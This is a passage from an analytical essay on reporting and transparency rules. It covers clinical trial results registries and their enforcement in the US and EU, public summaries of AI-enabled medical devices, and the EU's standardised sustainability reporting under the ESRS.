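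Very large trials also often fail to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 of them and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33, or 28%. Both 57% and 8% look unusual beside that figure, and with so few trials in each group, some of the difference could be luck. Kaplan and Irvin's results fit the theory that registration stopped researchers from picking their outcomes afterwards, but they say their design can't show cause and effect. It is a before-and-after comparison across four decades in which much else changed.

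### Results that sponsors never submitted

Compulsory fields can improve only the records that sponsors file. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre measured how often sponsors reported results under the 2016 rule in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report. Sponsors had submitted results for 64% of them, and on time for 41%. The share on time had not improved since July 2018. Companies did considerably better than universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government, which suggests that some sponsors fail to report because they lack staff to do the paperwork, and not only because they want to hide results.

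Reporting had nevertheless improved over the longer term. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* examined 12,240 cancer trials. Researchers reported results within two years, either on ClinicalTrials.gov or in a journal, for 5.1% of the trials that ended in or before 2007 and 39.1% of those that ended in 2017. The law probably helped, but journal publication also increased over the period, so this comparison can't show by how much.

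German universities show roughly what happens with much less legal pressure. Guidelines and research funders had called for researchers there to post summary results in a registry within one to two years. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* found that they did so for fewer than 10% of trials, whatever the year of completion. They mostly published in journals instead, and 31% of trials still had no journal article five years after ending. The contrast with American figures isn't purely an effect of the law, because universities also lag behind companies in the United States.

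In 2026, the FDA published its own estimate that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and highly likely to fall under the law. This figure may not be comparable with the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' cohort. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the FDA didn't disclose which years it had examined or how many of the trials were for devices. The FDA also counted results as submitted even if they arrived three years late.

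People disagree about why results are missing. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said companies suppressed unfavourable results far too often. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, write that sponsors more often miss deadlines, lose staff or fail to decide who is responsible, and that some sponsors no longer exist. They are lawyers who write for the industry, so they have some reason to be charitable. The FDA's 29.6% figure can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show whether the missing results were less favourable than the others.

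How much missing results mislead readers depends on why they are missing. Suppose 50 of 100 trials had favourable results and 30 results are missing. If sponsors simply forgot to report them, regardless of outcome, about 35 of the 70 published results will be favourable, which matches the true share of 50%. If all 30 missing results are unfavourable, 50 of the 70 published results will be favourable, or 71%, and the treatments will look better than they are.

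### Thousands of reminders and no fines

On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some of the trials had no results, and others may have been stuck in the National Library of Medicine's quality review. The agency called the messages an extra step because its normal procedure begins with a stronger letter.

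That first letter is a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days before the FDA looks at the case more closely. If the FDA then decides that the sponsor broke the law, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. It can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding and, if the sponsor doesn't correct the problem within 30 days of the notice, up to another $10,000 a day. At these statutory amounts, which the government raises for inflation, a sponsor that left the problem uncorrected for a year beyond the 30 days could owe more than $3.6 million.

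The FDA has rarely gone beyond pre-notices. Wicks and Clissold counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. AGG's *Open Up Your Eyes* reports 39 pre-notices for 2023. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of formal notices still had eight entries and listed no penalties. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, likewise found in *Analyzing delays and enforcement challenges in FDA clinical trial reporting oversight* that the agency had never fined a sponsor under this law.

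The FDA sent only 232 pre-notices in 13 years, while more than 3,000 trials had apparent problems in a single month, so most sponsors had little reason to expect even a first letter. Formal notices may be rare partly because many sponsors submit their results once they get a pre-notice, in which case the FDA has no need to go further. The table lists a later response letter for six of the eight formal notices.

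The FDA has preferred publicity to fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency began to publish its pre-notices after the same campaign group petitioned it, but cited its discretion in refusing to commit to imposing penalties. In *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026), an FDA spokesperson said that sponsors who ignored the March reminders might face pre-notices, formal notices or fines.

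Sponsors face one other legal risk when they file certain applications to market a product, because they must certify that they have complied with the registry's rules. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals heightened enforcement focus on ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* notes that knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime, though the firm thinks prosecution highly unlikely. A company that abandons a drug after a bad trial never has to sign the form for it, so this check is weakest where results are most likely to be unfavourable.

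Since the reminders, the FDA has taken further action in at least two cases. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that the agency sent letters in October to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma for failing to report results. Duchesnay's letter came about seven months after the FDA's first letter and more than four years after the company had entered its unfinished results. If both letters are formal notices, the FDA has issued at least ten since 2021.

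### The European register

A newer European Union law imposes a similar duty. Sponsors must post results in the EU's register, CTIS, within 12 months of the end of a trial, or six months if the patients were children, unless they get an extension. The law lists 24 elements that a results document must contain, according to *CTIS legal violations in France* (2026), by the French campaign group Formindep.

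An academic study that counted these extensions found that about half of the trials due to report were breaking the law. It checked documents for only two of the 24 elements (the number of participants and the results for every primary outcome), and some documents failed even that check. Formindep's list of French cases includes trials by the Gustave Roussy cancer institute and Grenoble's university hospital. All of these sponsors had uploaded something, so they would have passed as compliant in a simple count of uploads.

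The study led to action fairly quickly. Bruckner (2026) recounts in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that 20 health groups wrote to the agency in June 2026, and that it announced measures in July. The agency now publishes quarterly figures on missing results. The register automatically sends sponsors reminders before, on and after the deadline, and since the summer sponsors can also get these by email. National regulators, who are responsible for enforcing the law, now receive information about overdue trials. A few months earlier, one of these regulators had told Bruckner's organisation that it couldn't identify overdue trials.

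The agency's latest figures show results missing for less than 10% of the trials due to report. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that only 48% had results posted within the legal deadline. Both figures can be right, because if sponsors of 100 trials posted 48 results on time and 43 late, only 9 would be missing. Sponsors may also have posted some late results since November 2025, the date of the data used in the paper. A dashboard built by a team in Poland shows a third compliance rate, possibly because outsiders don't have full information about extensions. So even measures of completeness are hard to compare unless it is clear whether they count late, partial and extended reports.

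Bruckner sees two remaining weaknesses. Regulators don't appear to check whether the uploaded documents contain everything the law requires, and the reminders don't seem to escalate to formal warnings. The American system is stronger on the first point because library staff review every submission, and it nominally has a series of formal warnings. The European agency is more systematic about reminding sponsors before they miss a deadline.

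The European reminders should be enough to keep the number of missing results low if most sponsors simply forget to report, but if sponsors are hiding bad results, some should stay missing and regulators would probably need fines to get them. Neither register yet offers a good test of fines, since the American penalties have not been enforced. Even a lasting improvement in Europe would provide only another before-and-after comparison, and its cause would be hard to identify because the new reminders, the published figures and the campaign all arrived within a few months of each other. The best evidence for compulsory fields is still Riveros and colleagues' comparison of two reports on the same trial, which covers only sponsors who had already filed.

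## What do medical device submissions reveal to regulators and to the public?

Most of what a device manufacturer sends the FDA stays confidential, whereas a clinical trial registry publishes nearly everything its staff review. A device submission can therefore be complete for the regulator and still leave outsiders without the facts they need to compare two devices.

STREAM allows a similar split for the sensitive details of AI tests. AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that looks for signs of disease on scans, are a good test of how much outsiders learn under such a split. The FDA publishes a list of these devices, and several research groups have read the public summaries for hundreds of them.

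### The American routes to market

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that a device's regulatory route depends mainly on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

| Route | Which devices use it | What the manufacturer must show | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble an existing one | Substantial equivalence to the existing device, called the predicate | A summary, usually by the manufacturer |
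| De Novo review | New kinds of device with low to moderate risk | Reasonable safety and effectiveness, without a predicate | The FDA's decision summary |
| Premarket approval | Devices that could cause serious injury or illness | Safety and effectiveness, under the strictest requirements | A summary of safety and effectiveness data |

Federal regulations require a 510(k) summary to give the manufacturer's contact details, name the device and its predicate, describe the device and its intended use, and compare its technology with the predicate's. If the manufacturer relied on performance tests, it must briefly discuss them and give its conclusions. For clinical tests, the discussion should cover the people tested, the results and any complications, where applicable. A manufacturer can skip the summary if it promises to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing.

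The summary for a premarket approval contains more information. It describes when doctors should use the device, what the alternatives are, where the manufacturer has already sold it, what the studies found and which harms occurred.

These rules specify which topics a summary must cover but mostly don't specify which measures it must report. Lin and colleagues excerpt one 510(k) summary, for a family of Siemens scanners, which reports that features such as resolution and image quality "met the predetermined acceptance criteria". The FDA's reviewers can ask what the criteria were and by how much the scanners passed, but a hospital with only this statement can't tell whether a rival scanner did better.

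The 510(k) route has a built-in comparison, but only with a predicate the manufacturer chose. Lin and colleagues warn that small increases in risk could build up over generations of devices, because a predicate may have reached the market without rigorous clinical testing. In an invented example, the first device detects 90% of cases, and reviewers accept each new device if it is within two percentage points of its predicate. The fifth successor could then detect only 80%, even though every summary correctly reported a small difference. For about a third of the AI devices cleared this way, the chain of predicates starts with a device that had no AI.

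### A form that flags missing answers

Manufacturers must now prepare 510(k) submissions with eSTAR, an electronic template that guides them through the required sections. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA eSTAR Electronic Submission Template*, a consultant's guide, traces the requirement to guidance the FDA issued in October 2023. The requirement was extended to De Novo requests on 1 October 2025. A banner on the form changes when the manufacturer has completed the required parts, so a company can find gaps before it submits.

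FDA staff used to check by hand whether a submission was complete enough to accept, and could refuse it if not. According to the FDA's *510(k) Submission Process*, a properly prepared eSTAR file should already be complete, so the agency doesn't expect to run that check on it. The FDA scans the file for viruses and gives it a technical screening. If something is missing, it emails the company to say what. The agency can reject a file at this stage, according to MedDeviceGuide.

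Software can detect a missing test report, but a reviewer has to judge whether an attached report supports the manufacturer's claim. After the screening, reviewers can send the company a request for additional information about the substance of the evidence.

The FDA also numbers each version of the form. Its *eSTAR Program* explains that a manufacturer can keep using an older major version if the changes don't affect its device. Once the FDA has acknowledged a submission, the company keeps the same version when it answers later questions. Reviewers therefore know which set of questions a company was answering, which readers of AI safety frameworks can't always tell.

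Nobody seems to have published a study of whether eSTAR made submissions more complete or reviews faster. For two years, manufacturers had to use eSTAR for 510(k) submissions but not for De Novo requests. Researchers could compare how often the FDA asked for additional information under each route, before and during those years. The comparison would be imperfect because some manufacturers used the form voluntarily and De Novo devices are by definition less familiar to reviewers. But it would separate the effect of the form from any general change at the FDA better than a before-and-after count.

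Even if eSTAR made submissions much more complete, it would mainly help the FDA. The completed form is confidential, and the public summary could still contain as little detail as before.

### What the summaries of AI devices leave out

Lin and colleagues examined 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. All but 23 used the 510(k) route, and about three-quarters were for radiology. Six researchers extracted information from the decision summaries, and the whole team discussed disagreements.

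| Information | Share of the 691 devices whose summary gave it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Whether the data came from before or after the study began | 44.1% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 28.2% |
| Sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the device detects) | 24.0% |
| Specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears) | 22.0% |
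| Number of study sites | 18.4% |
| Separate results for groups such as men and women | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics of the participants | 4.5% |

Only six summaries reported a randomised trial, and only three reported patient outcomes such as survival. The 8.7% figure is striking because the original model card was meant mainly to report results separately for different groups.

Missing sample sizes matter because they tell readers how far to trust a score. Where summaries gave a size, the median was 300 people, and the range ran from 5 to more than 374,000. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases in a study of 300 people, half of whom have the disease. The margin of error on that 90% is:

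1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 150) ≈ 0.048

The true figure could easily be anywhere from about 85% to 95%, so a rival that scored 93% in a similar study might be no better. If the study had included 15,000 people with the disease, the margin of error would shrink to about half a percentage point. A reader who doesn't know the sample size can't tell how precise the figure is.

These figures don't show what the FDA knew. Its reviewers may have seen the sample size, the participants' ages and the results for each group, which the manufacturer then left out of the summary, or nobody may have collected them. The public can't tell which happened, and the same is true of missing AI test results, but with medical devices the regulator can.

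The regulatory route may also affect whether safety results are reported. They were missing for 73% of the 510(k) devices, compared with 45% of the De Novo devices and one of the three with premarket approval. This is consistent with the stricter requirements of the De Novo and premarket approval routes, but 23 devices are too few to measure the difference well, and riskier devices would probably have undergone more safety testing whatever the route.

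Few readers can fill the gaps from other sources. Lin and colleagues found a related peer-reviewed article for 39.4% of the devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, from August 2026, counts 34 devices with a registered trial, or 2.5%. Among radiology devices, three of 1,059 had one. Nearly all AI devices therefore have no public plan or registry record to compare with the summary.

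### Two reviews of almost the same devices

Another review covered 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and its figures differ a lot from those of Lin and colleagues. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiology*, the review found demographic data in about 22% of summaries, compared with 4.5% for Lin and colleagues. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* cites the same review as finding that 1.9% of devices had a linked publication, compared with 39.4% for Lin and colleagues.

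The two sets of devices must overlap almost completely, so the methods probably explain most of the difference. Lin and colleagues searched two research databases for articles, up to three times per device. The other figure looks like a count of links that manufacturers provided, which would be much lower. The gap on demographics may depend on whether a single fact, such as the participants' ages, counted as reporting demographics.

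The exact percentages depend on the definitions, but both reviews found that most summaries lacked demographic data, and one found race or ethnicity in only 3.6% of them. Comparing one review's figure for an early period with the other's for a later period could suggest a trend that comes only from the different definitions.

The same caution applies to devices whose summaries do report the same measures. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reviewed 20 products approved in Japan. One, which the manufacturer tested on 190 cases, 83 with confirmed COVID-19, had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 90.7%. Another, tested on 174 cases, 87 with COVID-19, had a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 47.1%.

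The second product missed fewer infections but raised far more false alarms. It might be a worse product, or its manufacturer might have set it to raise an alarm on weaker evidence. The participants may also have differed, for example in how ill they were. Readers couldn't check this, because none of the 20 products had complete information on participants' sex, age and ethnicity or nationality, and 16 had only the number of cases. One manufacturer gave separate results for four brands of scanner, but not for men and women.

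### Did reporting improve after 2021?

In October 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles, which were not binding, called for study participants who represent the intended patients and for clear information for users. Lin and colleagues compared devices the FDA cleared before 2021 with those it cleared from 2021 onwards.

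| What was available | Before 2021 (437 devices) | 2021 or later (254 devices) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate results for different groups | 2.5% | 19.3% |
| Testing or validation data online | 1.6% | 28.4% |
| Whether the data came from before or after the study began | 39.4% | 52.4% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 36.8% | 13.4% |
| A related peer-reviewed article | 43.7% | 31.9% |

The first three rows improved, and the increase in reporting of results for different groups is far too large to be chance. But we can't attribute all of the improvement to the principles. The later period starts nine months before they appeared, and the earlier figures are averages over more than 25 years, so reporting may already have been improving by 2020. In January 2021, the FDA had also published an action plan for AI software that emphasized transparency.

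The fall in safety results is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues included electrical testing and testing of materials that touch the patient in what they counted as safety assessment. If more of the recent devices are pure software, fewer need such tests, and the share with safety results could fall without manufacturers becoming less open. The fall in articles may be partly because researchers had years to write about the older devices and only months for some of the newest.

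Later data suggest that demographic reporting continued to improve. *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes* cites a count by the news site STAT of 161 AI products that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2020. Manufacturers had disclosed the amount of patient data used in validation for only 73 products. They broke the data down by gender for 13 of those 73 and by race for seven.

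*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. It found the participants' sex in 43.5% of summaries and race or ethnicity in 15.5%. If none of STAT's other 88 products had a breakdown, the earlier shares were 8% for sex and 4% for race or ethnicity. Different people did the counting, but that probably doesn't explain a rise from 8% to 43.5%. Performance reporting remained poor, with both sensitivity and specificity in fewer than a fifth of the 2024 summaries.

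The 2024 summaries also described a predetermined change control plan for 16.7% of the devices. Under such a plan, the manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance how the manufacturer may modify the AI after authorisation, so the manufacturer does not need to file a new submission for each agreed change. As a result, a hospital may be using a later version of the AI than the one whose scores appear in the summary.

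### The FDA's model card is still a suggestion

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a more uniform way to describe AI devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card in one appendix and an example 510(k) summary containing a model card in another. The second matters more to outsiders, because a card that stays in the confidential file would help only the reviewers.

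According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA had planned to publish the draft guidance by the end of September 2024, but it missed that deadline. Chen's *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA doesn't seem to have finalised it since.

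A final version would only make recommendations, so the model card would not become compulsory. It might still have considerable influence, because ignoring the FDA's advice, unlike ignoring advice in a research paper, may lead to more questions and a slower review. But a manufacturer could satisfy the FDA without publishing a card if reviewers ask only for the facts and don't care where they appear.

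### The European summary

In the European Union, a manufacturer of a higher-risk device applies to a notified body rather than a central regulator. A notified body is a certifier, usually private, that a national government has approved for the job. It examines the technical file, which remains confidential.

Before the current EU regulation, manufacturers didn't have to publish clinical data when a device entered the market, as *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe* explains. The regulation now requires a summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and for Class III devices, the highest risk class. Official guidance provides a template. The manufacturer must cover:

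- what the device is, what it is for and who should not use it;
- earlier versions of the device and how they differ;
- other ways to diagnose or treat the condition;
- the technical standards that the manufacturer applied;
- the clinical evidence, including plans to follow up patients after sale;
- the training that users need;
- remaining risks, side effects and warnings.

The section on alternatives could help outsiders more than a comparison with a predicate, because patients and doctors usually choose between treatments rather than between a device and its predecessor. The manufacturer must also write the summary so that the intended user, and the patient where relevant, can understand it easily, as *Medical device regulation (MDR) from a dental perspective* notes.

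The notified body then validates the summary by checking that it contains the required parts and agrees with the confidential file. This goes further than the checks on a trial registry entry, because the notified body can catch a summary that omits a complication described in the full evidence. The notified body's independence is less certain, because the manufacturer chooses and pays it.

After validation, the notified body uploads the summary to EUDAMED, the EU's device database. In 2022, *The European Medical Device Regulation* described the database as delayed, with voluntary use of the finished parts and temporary arrangements for the rest. The database's first compulsory modules were due to start in May 2026. There is little published evidence on how many summaries the public can find or how good they are, so the European design has not been shown to work as well in practice as it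 appears to on paper.

*The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* points out that few AI devices are implants or in Class III, so most don't need a public summary. EUDAMED records whether a device is software, but not whether it uses AI.

Where no summary is required, companies have published widely different amounts of information. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public information on 14 radiology products in Class IIb, one step below the highest class, and the scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. For most products, the researchers found nothing on how the company collected its training data or whom the data described, and four products had no published validation results. A separate survey of 100 European AI products, cited in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, found peer-reviewed evidence on performance for only 36.

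The American summaries are incomplete, but they are available for ordinary moderate-risk devices. An EU reader gets a more detailed and better-checked document for a heart valve, but often nothing for an AI tool that reads scans.

### A label for hospitals

Many AI tools in hospitals never go through FDA review. For example, a health-record system might warn that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, or to return to hospital within a month. In January 2024, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, 2024) published a rule covering predictive tools in federally certified record software. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for such tools.

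From January 2025, the software's developer had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool it supplied. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance, and how the developer validated it and would maintain it. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks.

The requirement covered any tool that learned relationships from training data and used them to predict, classify or recommend something. It applied at every level of risk (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024), so it included tools that the European summary would not cover. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. This gave developers a commercial reason to comply, much as journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials gave researchers a reason to register them.

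ONC then proposed to drop the requirement. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC's summary of the proposal, describes a plan to delete 34 of the office's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would remove the "model card" entirely. The California Attorney General (2026) responded with a letter to ONC that compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

ONC adopted the rule in October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that it deleted 14 criteria instead of 34, but the rule still drops the model card. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that it removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*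 (2026), so the old requirement still applies in early December and will have lasted just under two years when it ends.

ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already deal with the safety and fairness of algorithms. It expects the whole rule, including many changes unrelated to AI, to save $1.55 billion.

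Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) accepts the point about clinicians but argues that they were never the main readers. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters said the cards would be missed by the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor AI tools. They could use the attributes to question a vendor before a purchase and to check its promises afterwards. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review.

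I find ONC's argument from low use weak because a purchasing committee that reads the card once may protect thousands of patients, even if a doctor on a night shift has no time to study training data. But the opponents' case is also incomplete, because the debate seems to lack counts of how often committees used the cards or changed a purchase as a result. Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, though large hospital groups will find this easier than small ones. Each may also ask for something different, so the answers will probably become harder to compare.

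### Does the regulator's form serve other readers?

Regulators and outside readers often need to answer different questions. An FDA reviewer decides whether one device is acceptable and can ask the manufacturer for more information. A hospital chooses between several acceptable devices, using public information or whatever vendors will tell it. *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices* (Shick, Webber and colleagues, 2024), written by FDA staff, lists care providers, patients, caregivers and payers alongside regulators as people who make decisions about these devices.

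Suppose a hospital is choosing between two programs that detect strokes. Both find 95% of large strokes and 75% of small ones. The first manufacturer tested its program on patients of whom 85% had large strokes, and the second on patients of whom 65% did:

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 75% = 92%

0.65 × 95% + 0.35 × 75% = 88%

If the summaries give only 92% and 88%, the first program looks better, although the two are equally good. The reviewers can allow for the mix of patients because it is in their files. If the summaries gave separate results for large and small strokes, the hospital could also allow for the mix and estimate how each program would perform on its own patients.

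Longer summaries might not solve this. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) propose, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess whether a device is fair. The Siemens example fits this hypothesis, since a list of passed tests can be long without including any scores.

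The FDA could narrow the gap by requiring a few answers from the confidential submission to appear unchanged in the public summary, such as the sample size, the mix of patients, and the main results for each group. If reviewers needed this information, manufacturers have already compiled it, so publishing it would take little extra work. Manufacturers that already publish these figures don't seem to have found helping competitors a serious obstacle, though some would object on those grounds.

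## What changed when sustainability reporting moved to a common standard?

Companies write sustainability reports for the public. Unlike the FDA with medical devices, no regulator holds a fuller, confidential version. European rules at first let companies choose whether and how to report. Large companies then had to report, but could still choose their own method. Now the largest must follow one standard and pay someone to check their reports.

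### Top grades for incomplete reports

When reporting was voluntary, many large companies followed the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI). The version in use in 2007 had 79 core indicators, on topics such as discrimination and anti-competitive behaviour, and additional indicators for some industries. Reports carried a grade from C to A. An A meant the company had addressed every core indicator and every indicator for its industry, and a plus sign meant an outside party had checked the report.

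Boiral (2013), in *Sustainability reports as simulacra?*, looked at whether the top-graded reports included bad news. He took 23 reports covering 2007 from energy and mining companies, 19 graded A+ and four graded A. His team searched newspapers, campaigners' reports and government documents for harmful or controversial events involving these companies that year. Each event had to fall under a GRI indicator and appear in at least two independent sources.

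The team found 116 events. The companies reported 10% of them clearly, left out 54%, and mentioned the other 36% so vaguely or one-sidedly that a reader could hardly recognise the problem.

BP, for example, plainly reported paying a $12 million fine in Alaska. Shell's A+ report didn't mention that the French competition authority had accused it of fixing kerosene prices on Réunion, although two GRI indicators covered such cases. Newmont presented its Yanacocha gold mine in Peru as a leader in human rights but left out conflicts with local people and complaints about contaminated drinking water.

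Some of these events were unproven accusations, and Boiral chose two industries with serious environmental and social problems. A company could also reasonably disagree about which events were significant enough to report. But that would hardly explain why companies reported only one event in ten clearly. The grade showed that a company had written something under every heading, which it could do without mentioning its worst news.

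Readers also could not easily compare the reports. *Is sustainability performance comparable?* (Boiral and Henri, 2015) examined the reports of 12 mining companies, indicator by indicator, and concluded that no rigorous comparison was possible. Companies had departed from GRI's measurement instructions, given partial or ambiguous answers, and used different kinds of data for the same indicator. All 12 were in one industry and supposedly followed the same guidelines, so companies in different industries would probably have been even harder to compare.

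### A duty to report without a standard

In 2014, the European Union adopted a directive that made reporting compulsory for listed companies, banks and other "public-interest" companies with more than 500 employees. From the 2017 financial year, their reports had to cover the environment, employees, human rights and corruption. One of the directive's stated aims was to make the information more comparable.

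The EU directive did little to make reports comparable, because it told companies which subjects to cover but not how to measure them. According to *An Overview of Corporate Sustainability Reporting Legislation in the European Union* (2024), countries had some discretion when they wrote the directive into national law, and the European Commission's guidelines on method were not binding. Critics repeatedly complained that the reports were inconsistent, unreliable and hard to compare.

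Suppose one steelmaker reported how many litres of water it took from rivers, and another reported what share of its water it recycled. Both would have reported on the environment, but readers couldn't tell which company used more water. The trial registries had the same problem, because sponsors could fill in a compulsory field with different kinds of numbers.

### Data points, materiality and checks

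The EU replaced the 2014 directive with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which first applied to some companies for the 2024 financial year. It requires companies to follow the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS). EFRAG, a non-profit association that advises the European Commission, drafted these standards, and the Commission adopted them in 2023.

The ESRS cover ten topics, such as climate change, pollution, a company's own workforce and business conduct. Each topic has a list of data points, individual facts or figures that a company may have to report. The company must put those that apply in its management report, next to its financial information, and get an outside firm to check them.

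Under the CSRD, a company reports on the topics it decides are material, using a test called double materiality. A topic is material if the company significantly affects people or the environment in that area, or if the topic significantly affects the company's finances. A factory that pollutes a river might have to report the pollution even if its profits are safe. A factory that uses little water but would have to close in a drought might have to report on water because of the financial risk. Under the accounting definition of materiality, which depends on what would influence investors, the first factory might not have had to report the pollution.

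The test makes reports more relevant, but it also gives companies a large and legitimate reason to report differently. In an invented example, two identical food companies rate their effect on local water from 0 to 10 and treat anything above 6 as material. One leaves its water-saving measures out of the rating and gets 8. The other includes them and gets 4. The first company publishes a chapter on water, and the second publishes nothing about it. A reader might wrongly conclude that the second company uses less water.

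In *CSRD-reporting*, Müller looked at the first CSRD reports from companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. Some companies had assessed their effects before counting preventive measures, and others afterwards. Müller thinks such differences probably explain much of the variation in how much the reports grew.

### One emissions figure

Greenhouse gas emissions are relatively easy to standardise, because companies can express every gas as the tonnes of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The ESRS also use three standard categories: emissions from what a company controls, such as its boilers and vehicles (Scope 1), emissions from producing the energy it buys (Scope 2), and emissions from the rest of its value chain, including suppliers and customers (Scope 3).

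The revised ESRS still let companies use either financial or operational control to decide which emissions to report as their own. In an invented example, Larch and Maple are identical companies. Each owns factories that emit 100,000 tonnes a year. Each also runs a plant for an investor who controls the plant's finances, and that plant emits 40,000 tonnes a year. Larch chooses financial control and reports Scope 1 emissions of 100,000 tonnes, while Maple chooses operational control and reports 140,000 because it includes the plant.

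Each company also buys €200 million of parts. Larch multiplies this by an industry average of 0.4 kg per euro and gets 80,000 tonnes for Scope 3. Maple asks its suppliers for measurements, which add up to 50,000 tonnes.

| | Larch | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 | 100,000 tonnes | 140,000 tonnes |
| Scope 3 | 80,000 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| Total | 180,000 tonnes | 190,000 tonnes |

An auditor could approve both reports, even though the companies are identical and reported different figures on every line. The totals are close only because the two differences partly cancel. If each company states its boundary and lists the plant separately, a reader can correct the Scope 1 figures. Correcting Scope 3 would be harder, because Larch never asked its suppliers. Müller found that real companies often had limited first-hand data on their value chains.

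Digital tagging should eventually make such figures easier to collect. A company attaches a standard machine-readable label to each fact, so software can pull the Scope 1 figure from a thousand reports at once. The CSRD requires tagging, but companies haven't started doing it. According to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*, EFRAG was still consulting on the list of labels in November 2026 and planned to finish it by the end of the year. Tagging could spread mistakes faster if people download Larch's and Maple's totals without the notes on method.

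### What 905 reports had in common

The second edition of EFRAG's *State of Play* report (2026) describes how companies were using the ESRS. EFRAG collected 905 sustainability statements for the 2025 financial year, all in English and checked by an outside party. An AI system then answered 18 questions about each one.

EFRAG's staff checked the AI's answers by hand for 5% of the statements, or about 45. They rewrote the instructions for each question until the AI made fewer than three major errors and fewer than five minor ones. Two major errors in 45 statements is a rate of about 4%. The rate in the other 860 could easily be higher, especially if the staff used the same 45 statements to refine the instructions and to test them.

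Almost all companies considered climate change (99%), their own workforce (99%) and business conduct (95%) material. They differed much more on the other environmental topics, and many that considered one of these material gave no figures for it.

| Topic | Companies that considered it material | Share of these that gave figures |
|---|---|---|
| Resource use and circular economy | 67% | 42% |
| Pollution | 42% | 28% |
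| Biodiversity | 41% | 13% |
| Water | 35% | 22% |

By these percentages, only about 48 of the 905 companies gave any figures on biodiversity. The others may still have followed the rules, since a company can consider a topic material but decide that a particular figure isn't. But anyone comparing companies on biodiversity would have had few figures to use.

Reports also lacked detail about location. Where companies covered pollution, water, biodiversity or resource use, 77% reported only for the company as a whole. Almost none broke down their water use by river basin. A litre of water matters much more in a dry region than in a wet one, so two companies that use the same amount of water can have very different effects.

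Only 7% of the companies that considered supplier relations material gave their average payment time for small and medium-sized suppliers. Companies said this was difficult because their software couldn't identify these suppliers and there was no single definition of a small or medium-sized supplier.

Even a precisely defined figure can be easy to misread. The standard measure of the gender pay gap is the difference between men's and women's average pay, as a percentage of men's. It doesn't separate unequal pay for the same job from a shortage of women in senior jobs. The average gap was 14.3%, and it was widest in finance. Only 12% of companies also published a figure adjusted for things like role and seniority, so readers could compare the gaps but mostly couldn't tell what caused them.

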